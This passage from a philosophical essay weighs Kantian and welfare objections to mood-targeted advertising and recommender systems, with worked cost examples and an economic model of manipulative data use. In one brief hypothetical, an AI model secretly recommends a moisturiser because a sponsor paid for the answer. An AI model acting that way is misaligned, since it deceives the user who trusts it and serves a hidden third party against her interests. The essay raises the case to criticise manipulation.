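What Ricardo would have accepted is a good guide when nobody can ask him, but if the site could easily have asked, guessing his answer looks more like a way to avoid a refusal. Kleingeld's demand for actual consent is stricter here, and Aylsworth's test can't fully replace it because the two concern different questions. For example, Ricardo's new interest in the news may be his own even if the site was wrong to produce it that way.

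An assessor who applies Christman's conditions to the low-mood ad should ask the woman about it on an ordinary afternoon, because her mood may inhibit the reflection that the second condition requires if she still feels unattractive. The assessor should also describe the whole process to her, including the inference about her mood, since asking whether she is happy with the cream would only show what she thinks of the product.

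The test also works less well for children and teenagers. Aylsworth doubts that young children can reflect on their desires in the way it requires, so an advertiser can't rely on their acceptance. A 14-year-old is a harder case, because she can reflect, but perhaps not very well when she feels worthless.

### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss's 2005 argument challenges every account in this debate that explains the wrong of manipulation by its effect on autonomy. She first claims that people who are manipulated still make choices. Martin and Strudler set out the version about deception in *Much Ado About Truth* (2012). In this version, people act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Because deception doesn't stop them from doing so, it doesn't undermine their autonomy, and if it is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason.

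Buss supports her second claim, that an autonomous person need not reject manipulation, mainly with the example of courtship. People who are falling in love hide how keen they are and wait for the right moment to call. Few of them would want a world in which everyone simply disclosed their feelings.

Martin and Strudler answer the first claim with a thought experiment. Scientists secretly remove your brain, put it in a vat and feed it illusions, so your life seems to go on as before. Each morning you decide to have pancakes, and you see the decision as justified. But there are no pancakes and you have no mouth. If you knew this, you couldn't make the same choice. So a choice can seem justified to the person who makes it and still not be autonomous.

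They don't think every mistake reduces autonomy. Columbus wrongly expected to reach India, but he knew he was taking a risk, and the decision to sail was his own. They hold that the deeper someone's factual error, the less autonomous the choice, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

This is a good reply for people who have been deceived, but it is only of limited help to the woman who saw the low-mood ad. She knows what the cream is and what it costs. She is mistaken about why the ad appeared that evening, and she could learn the reason and still buy the cream. If learning it would have made her refuse, the mistake mattered to her choice, but it was still much less basic than a mistake about whether the cream existed.

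Martin and Strudler also argue that deception can compromise autonomy by betraying trust. They discuss Johannes in Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, who makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, and then abandons her. Because she trusts him, she lets him settle what she believes about him, and so he controls what she bases her decisions on. Something similar could happen when a woman relies on an AI assistant to tell her truthfully which moisturiser suits her, and it recommends one because a sponsor has secretly paid for the answer. She hardly relies on an ad in a feed this way, unless she believes the platform has promised not to use her moods.

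They do say that a seducer can wrongfully exploit someone's weaknesses without deceiving them, and they compare this with offering alcohol to a struggling alcoholic. Such exploitation is their closest case to the low-mood ad, and they regard it as an attack on autonomy too. But their detailed argument against Buss is about false belief and trust. Anyone who uses that argument against a truthful ad still has to explain how exploiting a weakness reduces autonomy when the target makes up her own mind.

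The usual answer to Buss's second claim is that the manipulations an autonomous person would welcome, such as those of courtship, are not wrongful. Tillman tries to identify these manipulations in *Ethical Seduction*. Good seduction, in this account, indirectly engages desires that someone already has. It may strengthen positive emotions that the person is out of touch with, or remove troublesome inhibitions against something the person freely wants. But Eric Cave argues in *Sexual liberalism and seduction* that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperate circumstances. Buss can allow for such cases, because her claim requires only that an autonomous person could accept some manipulation.

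### Is a platform like a suitor?

A company could use Buss's example of courtship to defend its advertising. If lovers may choose their moment and conceal their motives, perhaps a cosmetics company may too. Whether the comparison works depends on what makes courtship acceptable.

Martin and Strudler find an acceptable case in Beatrice and Benedick, the quarrelling couple in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*. Each pretends to despise the other. They trade insults from behind masks at a ball, and their friends trick each into believing the other is sick with love. Although the first half of the play contains hardly any honest conversation, nobody seems to have wronged either of them. They regard each other as equals, both are playing the same game, and each is complicit in the seduction.

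Martin and Strudler suggest that you don't violate people's autonomy by deceiving them if you reasonably see yourself as acting for their sake and are not trying to correct a defect in them. The deception must also be essential to some good that they share. For example, you might invent an errand to get a friend to the airport, where his wife is about to surprise him by returning from military service in Iraq. The surprise is good for him, and telling him the truth would ruin it.

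The low-mood ad fails this test badly. The company is acting to increase its sales. The woman gains nothing from the secrecy, because the cream would work just as well if she knew why she had seen the ad. Unlike Beatrice and Benedick, she is also not complicit.

The user and the platform are also far from equal. Vold and Whittlestone (2019), in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting*, call the situation "highly asymmetric", since technology companies hold enormous amounts of information about their users, including things the users may not know about themselves, while users know very little about the companies. Beatrice can ask her friends about Benedick and watch his face when she insults him, but a user can't watch an ad auction that takes place just before her screen refreshes. Unlike Johannes, the platform can also try two approaches on a hundred thousand people and keep the one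 that works better.

Unequal knowledge isn't wrong in itself. A doctor knows far more about her patient than he knows about her, and he is usually glad that she does. But she has a duty to use that knowledge for his benefit, and we would object to a doctor who used a patient's test results to work out when he would overpay for vitamins. The platform's knowledge is troubling because the platform uses it to serve its own ends and the user has no good way to resist or reply.

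Patricia Greenspan's view raises a broader doubt about Buss's example. She thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that those terms vary. She also says that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, though it still limits them in important ways. If she is right, what lovers may do to each other is a poor guide to what a company may do to millions of strangers.

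That defeats the company's defence, but it doesn't refute Buss. She holds that the duty not to manipulate has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and an explanation based on relationships, if anything, supports her. A Kantian can concede this, because Renzo's objection to using someone's agency against her doesn't depend on any loss of personal autonomy.

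### What clicking "I agree" covers

Companies usually claim actual consent, and point to the terms that every user accepted on joining. If those terms say that the company uses people's activity to personalise ads, it has told them something true. But when people agree to personalised ads, they haven't obviously agreed to ads timed for the evenings when they feel worst. Similarly, a hotel guest who lets cleaners into her room hasn't agreed to let them read her diary, even though letting them in makes that possible.

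Vold and Whittlestone argue that companies should ideally obtain consent both for the data they collect and for how they use it in targeting. The distinction matters because innocent-looking data can support intimate inferences. They cite research that predicted people's sexual orientation and religious beliefs from their Facebook likes with high accuracy. A woman who knows that the platform records which photographs she deletes may not realise that it could infer anything about her mood from this, in which case she can't accept or refuse the inference.

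The company may also have trouble describing it. If its model represents her as a string of unlabelled numbers, no engineer can point to the one that means "feels unattractive". But the company can test what its system does and describe the result in plain words, such as "You may see more beauty ads on evenings when you delete photos of yourself." If it would be embarrassed to publish that sentence, it has some reason to think its users would object to the practice.

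More notices won't necessarily produce better consent. Vold and Whittlestone recall that European users grew tired of cookie notices after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. If someone clicks a notice away to get to a recipe, that is poor evidence that they accept what the notice describes. Failure to opt out is also hard to interpret, because many users ignore the controls that platforms already give them. If only 2% of users switch off mood-based ads, the other 98% may be content, or they may never have opened the settings page.

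A system can also produce the acceptance that its owner relies on. Suppose the platform tests two requests for permission to use people's moods. One appears at noon and explains the practice, and 12% of users agree. The other appears at one in the morning above a large button reading "Keep my feed great", and 70% agree. The second result doesn't show that most people accept the practice, because the platform got those clicks by asking people when they were tired, the same sort of method it uses to sell them products. Christman's second condition rules out acceptance of this kind.

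Slower effects are harder to judge. After ten years on the platform, a user may sincerely see nothing odd in a company watching her moods, because she has lived with it since school. Martin and Strudler describe an extreme version of the problem. You love dogs, but your spouse, a neuroscientist who hates them, secretly implants just enough new desires to make you give your schnauzer away wholeheartedly. When you find out, you can't simply consult your real wishes, because the new ones fit in with the rest. Martin and Strudler think you ought to feel confused.

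Every user has been shaped by outside influences, so a test that required an uninfluenced user would make every preference suspect. An assessor can still look for signs that the platform itself is sustaining users' acceptance of its influence. She could compare new users with long-standing ones, or ask people again after a month away from the app. If approval of mood-based ads falls from 60% to 25% after the break, the earlier figure deserves less weight, although some people may have forgotten what they liked about the service.

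She should also be careful about what she concludes from a survey. Suppose that 15% of users, when calm and given a clear explanation, say they would have accepted the low-mood ad. The company can't use their answer to justify showing the ad to the other 85%, and it can't tell which users are in the 15% without asking them.

### What people want their preferences to become

People also have wishes about how their preferences will develop, often called meta-preferences. A man may enjoy videos of car crashes and wish that he enjoyed them less, but his feed only has a record of what he watches.

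Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that this is a general fault of recommender systems, because they rely on clicks, likes and viewing time, which correlate poorly with second-order desires. Brown imagines stopping at a video for twelve seconds. The viewing time is the same whether he likes such videos and wants more of them, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it because he hated it, or stopped scrolling because his wife started talking to him. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that we can't infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether she is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

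Brown supports the argument with an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their smartphone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is strong evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, but it doesn't show which videos they regret watching or what they think of any particular recommender system.

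Brown goes too far in concluding that recommenders can't track second-order preferences because they rely mainly on behaviour. Setting a limit and asking to see fewer videos of some kind are also behaviour, and they show what people want on reflection much better than twelve seconds of staring does. If the man sets a midnight limit every afternoon and overrides it every night, the company has good evidence that he is not like the nurse who happily catches up on the news, and it could give the limit more weight than the viewing.

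Brown thinks one remedy is hard to avoid, which is to ask people what they want the system to recommend. Their answers will have faults of their own. Someone may say he wants documentaries because he would like to be the sort of person who watches them, and then resent every documentary he gets. His answer still has some value, since the company learns of an end he has at least considered. But if the company followed it rigidly, it would hold him to a passing ambition.

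People also discover what they want from things they didn't ask for. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If Netflix had shown her only what she requested, she might have taken longer to realise this. Brown therefore suggests telling users about the patterns the system has found and asking whether they would like more of the same. House could then have accepted, declined or wondered why she was being asked.

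Asking people what influence they accept suits a Kantian better than silently improving their tastes, because changing one's mind is part of setting one's own ends. If a woman asks for less celebrity gossip in June and searches for a film star in July, she may have slipped back into a habit she wants to drop, or she may have decided that gossip is harmless. The company should not decide for her which is true based on how long she stays on the site.

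### A user who asked to be pushed, and one who did not

One evening, an app infers that Nora and Priya both feel unattractive, and it prompts them to exercise. In January, after the app explained how it would guess her mood, Nora chose a setting that read "Push me to exercise when I feel bad about how I look". Priya installed the app to count her steps. Both women go for a run and feel better.

Nora's position is close to Samantha's with the hypnotist, because Nora accepted the goal and the method in advance, when she could think about them. Aylsworth says he would consent to similar treatment from an exercise app that reminds him of his streak of active days, even if it works through a surge of dopamine. When the app pushes Nora on an evening when she would rather stay in, it isn't working against her judgement, because she had such evenings in mind when she accepted it.

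Even so, Aylsworth warns that accepting the app's methods is not enough for autonomy, because a person's desire to exercise may come from an unhealthy and unrealistic body image that others have forced on them. A fitness company can't investigate the history of every customer's wishes, and trying would be insulting. But if Nora already runs for two hours a day and records almost nothing in the app's food diary, the company has a reason to stop pushing her to exercise, whatever she chose in January.

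Her permission can also go out of date, like the January goal of the user who was bored with running by March. The app may not reliably distinguish a change of mind from a lazy evening, so it should occasionally ask whether she still wants the setting on, but not on an evening when she feels bad about herself.

Priya did not accept being influenced this way. Vold and Whittlestone think targeted nudges can serve people's existing preferences, as when someone who bought a Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker, is nudged to walk more. That would support reminding Priya that she is 2,000 steps short of her usual total, but not using her unhappiness about her looks. They regard targeting people through their vulnerabilities as particularly unacceptable. They allow exceptions where information about vulnerabilities identifies who would benefit from support, but think consent is especially important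 in those cases.

When Priya learns what the app did, she may say she is glad. Her desire to run that evening may then have been her own by Aylsworth's test. But the company didn't know that she would be glad. If I take my neighbour's ladder while she is at home, I should still have asked first, even if she later says she doesn't mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which manipulation without permission is easier to defend. A woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems justified on balance, but helping her without it would have been better. The friend may have had only one evening and no other idea, whereas the fitness company could have asked Priya for permission on any day since she installed the app.

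## Comparing the Kantian judgement with a welfare judgement

Priya went running because an app exploited her low mood, and she felt better for it. A critic who judges manipulation only by its effects on people's welfare would find little to object to. The same critic might still condemn the low-mood ad, since it could lead a woman to pay too much for a cream. Such a critic often agrees with the Kantian about a particular ad, but for reasons that may no longer apply when the price or the product changes.

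### Wants, needs and markets

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the classic welfare argument against advertising in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Economists usually count it as a gain when people get what they want. As OpenStax's *The Influence of Advertising* explains, Galbraith worried that producers create many of the wants they then satisfy, which he called the "dependence effect". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he pictures a consumer beset by demons that give him a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". Selling the man a shirt is a doubtful service if the seller also created his passion for it. Galbraith thought the result was an economy with plenty of bigger cars and too few public parks.

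By this argument, there is nothing wrong with the price ad, because the runner was already looking for shoes. The low-mood ad is harder to judge, since the woman may have wanted better skin for years.

Burton Leiser defended advertising on welfare grounds, arguing that the morality of an ad depends on whether its audience actually needs the product, regardless of the ad's style. In *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, Villarán calls this the "you needed it anyways" defence. If the woman has painfully dry skin and the cream helps, Leiser would presumably excuse the timing. Villarán objects that Leiser would also have to excuse ads that treat women as objects, provided they sold something useful. A simpler problem is that someone can need a skin cream without needing this one. If a €4 tube from the chemist would work as well, her need doesn't justify selling her a €20 one on a bad evening.

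Michael Phillips defended manipulative advertising only as the lesser of two evils. He feared that if it disappeared, people would gradually lose the habit of consuming, society would become unstable and a more authoritarian government might follow. Villarán suspects that this is a slippery-slope argument. Even if Phillips is right about advertising as a whole, a single cosmetics company can stop timing its ads to low moods without destabilising society.

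Shiller and Akerlof, in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), blame competition more than particular advertisers. They think sellers will systematically exploit our weaknesses and ignorance as long as it is profitable. A review of the book, *Book Review* (2015), quotes their description of a "phishing equilibrium", in which every chance of more than ordinary profit is taken. In an advertising auction, for example, if one cosmetics company refuses to advertise to women in a low mood, those women could become cheaper to reach, and a less scrupulous rival could buy the space.

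This explains well why the practice might spread, but it makes a welfare judgement of any single company awkward. If a rival would have sold the same woman a similar cream that evening, the first company's ad made her hardly any worse off. A Kantian doesn't have this difficulty, because the company acted on its own maxim and can't defend itself by saying that somebody else would have treated her just as badly.

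### Choosers who know best

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, bases his welfare argument on John Stuart Mill's view that ordinary adults know far more about their own situation than any outsider does. A woman knows what else she could do with €20 and how much her skin bothers her. The manipulator lacks this knowledge, yet interferes with her use of it. His choice to manipulate her also counts against him, because someone who had her interests at heart could usually just tell her the facts. Sunstein therefore compares a self-interested manipulator to a thief, who takes something without real consent.

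Sunstein accepts that the argument has exceptions. He thinks we should celebrate, on welfare grounds, a manipulator who knew everything relevant, cared only about the people he manipulated and never made mistakes, although we would have to subtract any distress people felt at being manipulated from the benefits. He doubts that many real manipulators are like this.

Platforms give some reason to doubt Sunstein's premise about ignorance. A company with ten years of a woman's searches, purchases and returns may predict some of her choices better than she can. But predicting that she will buy the cream is different from knowing that she will think it worth the money. If a platform could also predict her later opinion, Sunstein's objection would be considerably weaker, but the Kantian objection would not change.

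There is also evidence that people misjudge their own interests. *Coercive Paternalism vs. Libertarian Paternalism vs. Antipaternalism* (Sunstein, 2025) describes three camps, one of which argues that findings about human error undermine Mill's principle and strengthen the case for mandates and bans. A Kantian can accept the findings and keep the objection, because respect for a person's choices doesn't depend on her making good ones.

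### A model of when data helps users and when it hurts them

Better data could lead a platform to recommend better products or to exploit people's misjudgements. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically when each happens.

A platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price *p*. The product's quality θ is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. At each moment the user gains θ − *p* from buying and the platform gains *p*. She can't observe θ directly, but a bad product normally produces bad news at a rate γ, and a single piece reveals that θ = 0.

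Some bad products are "glossy", which means they temporarily hide their bad news. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and let them win early. The gloss wears off at rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. Good products are never glossy in the model.

Let μ be the user's belief that a product is good, and λ the probability that it is still glossy if it is bad. While she keeps buying and hears no bad news, these change as follows:

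dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ

dλ/dt = λ[(1 − λ)γ − ρ]

The first equation describes a user whose confidence grows when nothing goes wrong, but more slowly if she thinks gloss may be hiding a fault. In the second equation, continued silence makes gloss a more likely explanation for a bad product, while the passage of time makes it less likely.

The platform charges μ, because the user will pay that much and a lower price would reduce revenue. Its profit is the expected value of ∫ *r*e^(−*rt*) *p* d*t*, and the user's utility is the expected value of ∫ *r*e^(−*rt*) (θ − *p*) d*t*, where *r* is the discount rate they share. The price cancels out when profit and utility are added, so total welfare depends only on how good the products are.

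Without special data, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product she thinks most promising until bad news about it arrives, then offers the next most promising one. Her beliefs are accurate on average, so she pays what the product is worth on average and her expected gain is zero.

With enough data on similar users, the platform can learn which products are glossy for her. She doesn't realise this, so she learns nothing from what it offers. Suppose 100 products look the same to her, of which 50 are good, 20 are bad and glossy, and 30 are bad without gloss. She will pay 0.5 for any of them at first. If the platform steers her away from the glossy ones, 50 of the remaining 80 are good, so she pays 0.5 for something worth 0.625 on average. If it steers her to a glossy one, she pays 0.5 for something worth nothing. The price she pays then rises as each quiet day makes her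 more confident. If the gloss never wore off, she would eventually rule out the 30 products without gloss and pay about 0.71, or 50/70.

The platform's choice depends on how long gloss lasts. If it lasts a long time, the platform can safely sell a glossy product, since no bad news will interrupt the payments. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ, the rate at which gloss wears off, is small enough, profits rise but users' utility and total welfare fall. When ρ is large enough, a glossy product will soon disappoint the user, so the platform earns more by guiding her to a better product, and everyone gains.

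They also prove that when gloss is long-lasting and the products look about equally promising, a wider choice can make users worse off. In the example, each product has a one-in-five chance of being glossy, so a platform with five products has a 67% chance of finding at least one glossy product to push, and a platform with twenty has a 99% chance.

The results depend on users not understanding what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not exploit its information at all.

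A low mood is a little like gloss, since it can make a cream look better than it is. In the model, short-lived gloss protects users because the platform wants to keep selling to them. A low mood also usually passes by the weekend, but that may not make the low-mood ad harmless. A company that expects to sell each woman a single tube has little to lose when she changes her mind, so an assessor should ask how much of its revenue comes from repeat customers.

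### An agreement with different exceptions

Sunstein argues in *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) and *Evaluating Manipulation* that Kantians and welfarists can both accept a moral right not to be manipulated, though he thinks the law should start with only the worst cases. Kantians can accept the right because manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and welfarists because it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who don't.

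He is probably right about ordinary cases, but the two groups hold different norms against manipulation. In his 2015 article, he describes the welfarist's norm as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works well but sometimes leads to serious errors. A welfarist should drop it when she is confident that manipulation will do good, but a Kantian would still object.

### The skin cream in euros

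Suppose the low-mood ad reaches 1,000,000 people and 20,000 of them buy a tube because of the targeting. This is a generous assumption, ten times the extra effect of a low mood in the earlier lift-test example. The cream sells for €20 and costs €8 to produce. Each buyer, on reflection, values it at €14.

- Buyers: 20,000 × (€14 − €20) = −€120,000
- Seller: 20,000 × (€20 − €8) = +€240,000
- Total: 20,000 × (€14 − €8) = +€120,000

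The seller may pay the platform part of its gain for the advertising space, but that leaves the total unchanged.

These sums leave out everyone who saw the ad and didn't buy. If the ad reminds people that they feel unattractive, and we value that distress at €0.15 for each person shown it, it costs users another €150,000. The total is now a loss of €30,000.

The exercise prompt leads 20,000 people to take a €10 class that is worth €18 to them, so they gain €160,000 between them.

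| Message | Users | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-mood ad, without distress | −€120,000 | +€240,000 | +€120,000 |
| Low-mood ad, with distress | −€270,000 | +€240,000 | −€30,000 |
| Exercise prompt | +€160,000 | €0 or more, if the class covers its costs | +€160,000 or more |

Someone who counts only users' welfare will reject the low-mood ad even without the distress, while someone who counts everyone's welfare equally will reject it only once the distress is included. Both will approve of the exercise prompt, unless it upsets people too. If it also went to 1,000,000 people and caused each of them distress valued at €0.15, users' gain would shrink to €10,000.

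Acemoglu and colleagues measure both users' utility and total welfare, and in their model long-lasting gloss reduces both. Buying the skin cream lowers the user's utility but raises total welfare, because the cream is worth less to the user than its price but more than it costs to make.

### Why the Kantian doesn't need the total

If the cream cost €16 to produce instead of €8, the total would be a loss of €40,000 even without any distress. A welfarist who had approved of the ad would have to change her mind. But the woman would have seen the same ad, for the same reason, and bought the same cream at the same price. It would be strange if the seller's production costs determined whether the platform had wronged her.

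The Kantian objects that the platform relied on her deciding badly. That objection doesn't depend on the seller's costs or on how many other people bought the cream, and it could hold even if she happened to benefit from the purchase. If the cream turned out to be worth €26 to each buyer, buyers would gain €120,000 and, leaving the distress aside, both welfare standards would favour the ad. But the platform might still have made the sale by using her despair about her looks.

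However, the Kantian can't ignore the figures altogether. If buyers think on reflection that a €20 cream is worth €14, that is some evidence that they decided badly. If they think it is worth €26, it is more plausible that the platform had simply found women who would like it.

The disagreement is plainer over the exercise prompt. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argues that we need to be more willing to manipulate people for their own good. He says manipulation is all around us anyway, and if well-meaning people hold back out of misplaced respect for autonomy, they leave us to be manipulated by people who mean less well. He also thinks it is more respectful to be sceptical about how well people deliberate. According to the Independent Institute, Mark White takes the opposite view, that paternalism denies people's autonomy even when planners know their interests better than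 they do.

Shafir's argument is strong where nobody can avoid influencing people, as when an employer has to decide whether to enrol new staff in the pension scheme by default. It is weaker for the fitness app, which could have sent Priya a cheerful reminder at noon. Worse manipulators exist, but that doesn't explain why the app had to use her unhappiness.

### Attempts that fail

Philosophers disagree about whether the low-mood ad would still be manipulation if it sold no extra cream. T. M. Wilkinson, whom Sunstein quotes, defines manipulation as intentionally and *successfully* influencing someone by methods that pervert choice, but Rudinow's definition and Noggle's first one also cover failed attempts.

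A welfarist who judges by actual results can find little wrong with a failed attempt apart from the distress and the wasted advertising budget. She has a stronger objection if she judges the decision by the results that could be expected when it was made. If the company thought there was a one-in-four chance that the targeting would cost buyers €120,000, it was willing to impose an expected loss of €30,000 on them. But this objection no longer applies when the company has good reason to think that its ad will fail, or that it will succeed and do people good.

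For a Kantian, the company acts on the same maxim whether or not the ad works, so it has acted badly either way. Users may not all have the same complaint, though. A pickpocket who finds an empty pocket has still acted as a thief, but his victim has lost no money. Similarly, a woman who scrolls past the ad for the cream can complain that the platform tried to exploit her, which seems less serious than actually exploiting her.

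Whether failed attempts at manipulation wrong people matters even when a campaign succeeds. In the example, 1,000,000 people saw the ad, and it caused 20,000 of them to buy. If only successful manipulation wrongs people, just those 20,000 have a complaint, but if attempts also count, so does everyone the platform selected for their low mood.

### Fifteen cents each

Each person's distress in the example is tiny, but the exact value placed on it determines whether the low-mood ad does more good than harm. The ad produces a net gain of €10,000 if the distress is valued at €0.11 per person, and a net loss of €10,000 if it is valued at €0.13. Nobody can measure a moment's unhappiness to within two cents, so a careful welfarist should say that she doesn't know whether the ad increases total welfare.

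Welfare accounts are good at adding up small harms. An irritation too minor for anyone to report can be serious when a platform inflicts it on a million people every evening, and a critic who looks for a single badly treated user will miss it. The Kantian objection concerns how the platform treats each person, and repeating a wrong across a million people doesn't obviously make it worse for any of them.

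In these sums, one person's gain can also make up for another's loss. Suppose half of the buyers value the cream at €24 and half at €4, which gives the same average of €14. The first half gain €40,000 between them and the second half lose €160,000. The total is still positive when the seller's €240,000 is included, but this does not compensate a woman who paid €20 for something worth €4 to her. Michael Sandel, whom Villarán quotes, complains that utilitarians can "run roughshod over individual people" in this way.

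Welfarists can answer part of this complaint by giving more weight to people who have less. If a euro matters twice as much to the buyers as to the company's shareholders, the buyers' loss of €120,000 counts as €240,000 and exactly cancels the seller's gain. This is an improvement, but a slightly more profitable ad would still pass the welfare test. The Kantian thinks the seller's profit should not be weighed against what the platform did to her at all.

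### When the system changes what people want

On reflection, a buyer values the cream at €14, but advertising can change that figure. A woman who would have said €14 in January may, after a year of low-mood ads, feel unable to leave the house without the cream and say €22. Buying it for €20 gains her €2 by her December preferences but loses her €6 by her January ones. For 20,000 such women, the total is a gain of €40,000 or a loss of €120,000, depending on which preferences are used.

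This is a more acute form of Galbraith's problem. If we always judge welfare by people's later preferences, a platform can score better by changing what its users want instead of changing its service. For example, a feed that makes a man content with whatever comes next will score very well on satisfaction. But if we always use earlier preferences, we have to count it as a loss when someone develops a new taste for opera.

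Jonathan Baron's *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016) offers a possible solution. Baron distinguishes good reflection, which is actively open-minded and helps people achieve their goals, from reflection that merely supports what they already favoured. In his view, manipulation is bad because it aims to prevent good reflection or the choice it would lead to. We could therefore ask what the woman would choose after reflecting well.

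That works for a single bad evening, since her goals are much the same before and after it. It is less helpful after a year, because the ads may have changed the goals she reflects with. If clear skin has become one of her main aims in life, she could reflect carefully and with an open mind and still buy two tubes.

An assessor can reduce the problem by looking for verdicts that don't depend on the choice of baseline. If a man says in January that he wants to sleep more, and in December that he wishes he had, then his late-night feed has made him worse off by both his earlier and his later preferences. When the two conflict, a welfarist has to say which preferences count and why. That is hard to do without asking how the person acquired the new ones, which is much the same question Christman raises in his historical account of autonomy.

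### A lipstick and a loan

A platform might use a woman's low mood to sell her a €5 lipstick, or a man's gambling problem to sell him a €5,000 loan. A Kantian might object that both ads use a person merely as a means, but that alone doesn't explain why the loan ad is so much worse.

She could say that the loan does more damage to the man's capacity to set and pursue his own ends. He may spend the next three years repaying it, with no money for the training course he had planned, while the woman has lost the price of a sandwich. This is a Kantian reason because it concerns what the man can still choose to do with his life. She could also point out that Kant thinks we have a duty to adopt other people's happiness as an end, so a Kantian has reason to care about the man's misery for its own sake.

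Both answers use some of the facts that a welfarist would use. A Kantian can consistently do this if she accepts that harm makes manipulation worse, but she has no way to weigh the harm against the wrong. If a regulator has only one investigator and must choose between a mildly exploitative ad that reaches ten million people and a ruinous one that reaches fifty people, the Formula of Humanity doesn't determine which ad to investigate. Even a rough welfare estimate would help the regulator decide.

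### Who decides that a purchase is foolish

The worked example assumed that the buyers valued the cream at €14. A critic who thinks skin cream is silly might substitute a lower figure. Sarah Skwire accused Shiller and Akerlof of something similar in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*. She said their book showed "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and of a lower social class than its authors.

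One of her examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in American airports. Shiller and Akerlof criticise it for tempting travellers with the smell of 880-calorie rolls. Skwire notes that they don't mention the bakery at Whole Foods, a more expensive grocer. In his review, *Kling on Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economist Arnold Kling adds that Shiller and Akerlof never show that the customers would rather not eat the rolls. He asks for an objective way to tell satisfying consumers from manipulating them. When Econlib (2015) posted part of the review, one reader replied that a latte and a Cinnabon had been the only bright spot in a job that took him through Chicago's O'Hare airport four times a week.

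Funerals are a harder example. Shiller and Akerlof describe an undertaker who arranges the caskets to lead a grieving family to an expensive one with a quilted velvet lining. Skwire thinks Shiller and Akerlof simply find the casket tacky. She compares them with the people who scolded London's poor for spending up to a tenth of the household budget on funeral insurance. Maud Pember Reeves defended those families in 1913, arguing that they were likely to lose at least one child and that a pauper's funeral showed the dead too little respect.

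Skwire is right that an expensive funeral doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the family. But her comparison leaves out the conditions under which each family decided. The London families paid for their insurance over months and years, with plenty of time to decide what a decent burial was worth to them. The family in the showroom is newly bereaved and has perhaps an hour to choose, with a salesman who arranged the room. They may want the velvet casket for good reasons and still object to how he sold it.

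The Kantian objection is less vulnerable to Skwire's criticism than a welfare-based one, because it concerns the seller's method and doesn't require anyone to show that the purchase was foolish. But a critic still makes the mistake Skwire describes if he reasons that only a weak person would buy a €20 cream, so the ad must have worked through weakness. An assessor should get her evidence from the buyers. She could offer them a full refund a month later and count how many take it, or ask people with similar incomes what they would pay on an ordinary day.

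### Counting autonomy as part of welfare

A welfarist might try to accommodate the Kantian objection by treating autonomy as one of the things that make a life go well. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, similarly suggests that we might see dignity either as a component of welfare or as an independent value.

Mill gives a reason to include autonomy in a welfare calculation. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses a passage in which he compares our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Someone who lets an app decide when she exercises may become fitter but worse at managing her own life, and a welfare calculation that counted only the exercise would leave out that loss.

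A welfare calculation can also include the value people place on autonomy. Suppose the exercise prompt goes to 1,000,000 people, and each of them values not having an app play on their low moods at €0.20. Sending the prompt then costs them €200,000 in total, more than the €160,000 that users gain from the classes, so the welfarist now agrees with the Kantian that the app shouldn't send it.

A welfarist view that values autonomy for its own sake is better than one that protects it only because it is useful. Santilli condemned irrational advertising for undermining people's ability to work out their real needs. Villarán objects that Santilli would have to give up autonomy whenever doing so increased welfare. A welfarist who values autonomy for its own sake can at least count losing it as bad for a person, even if that person never finds out.

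But if autonomy is one good among others, enough of the others can outweigh it. If the value of the class rises from €18 to €21, users gain €220,000, which is more than the €200,000, so the prompt is acceptable again. The welfarist can also trade one person's autonomy for another's. If manipulating Priya would somehow stop another company from manipulating five of her friends, the welfarist would favour manipulating her. A Kantian who regards the wrong as pro tanto might agree in an extreme case, but would say that Priya still has a complaint against the app, and that the benefit to her friends doesn't remove it.

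## Choosing remedies in product design and law

The most direct remedy for the low-mood ad is to stop timing it by the user's mood and instead show it to people who have searched for skin cream. A company that won't do this has milder options, and a legislator can impose some of them. Each corrects a particular fault, so an assessor needs to identify the fault in an ad or feed before recommending a change.

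### Disclosing the inference

A label such as "Shown because you seem sad" corrects the user's ignorance about why she is seeing the ad. It fails if she doesn't read it, or if reading it doesn't help her resist the ad. The company could also use the explanation itself to manipulate her.

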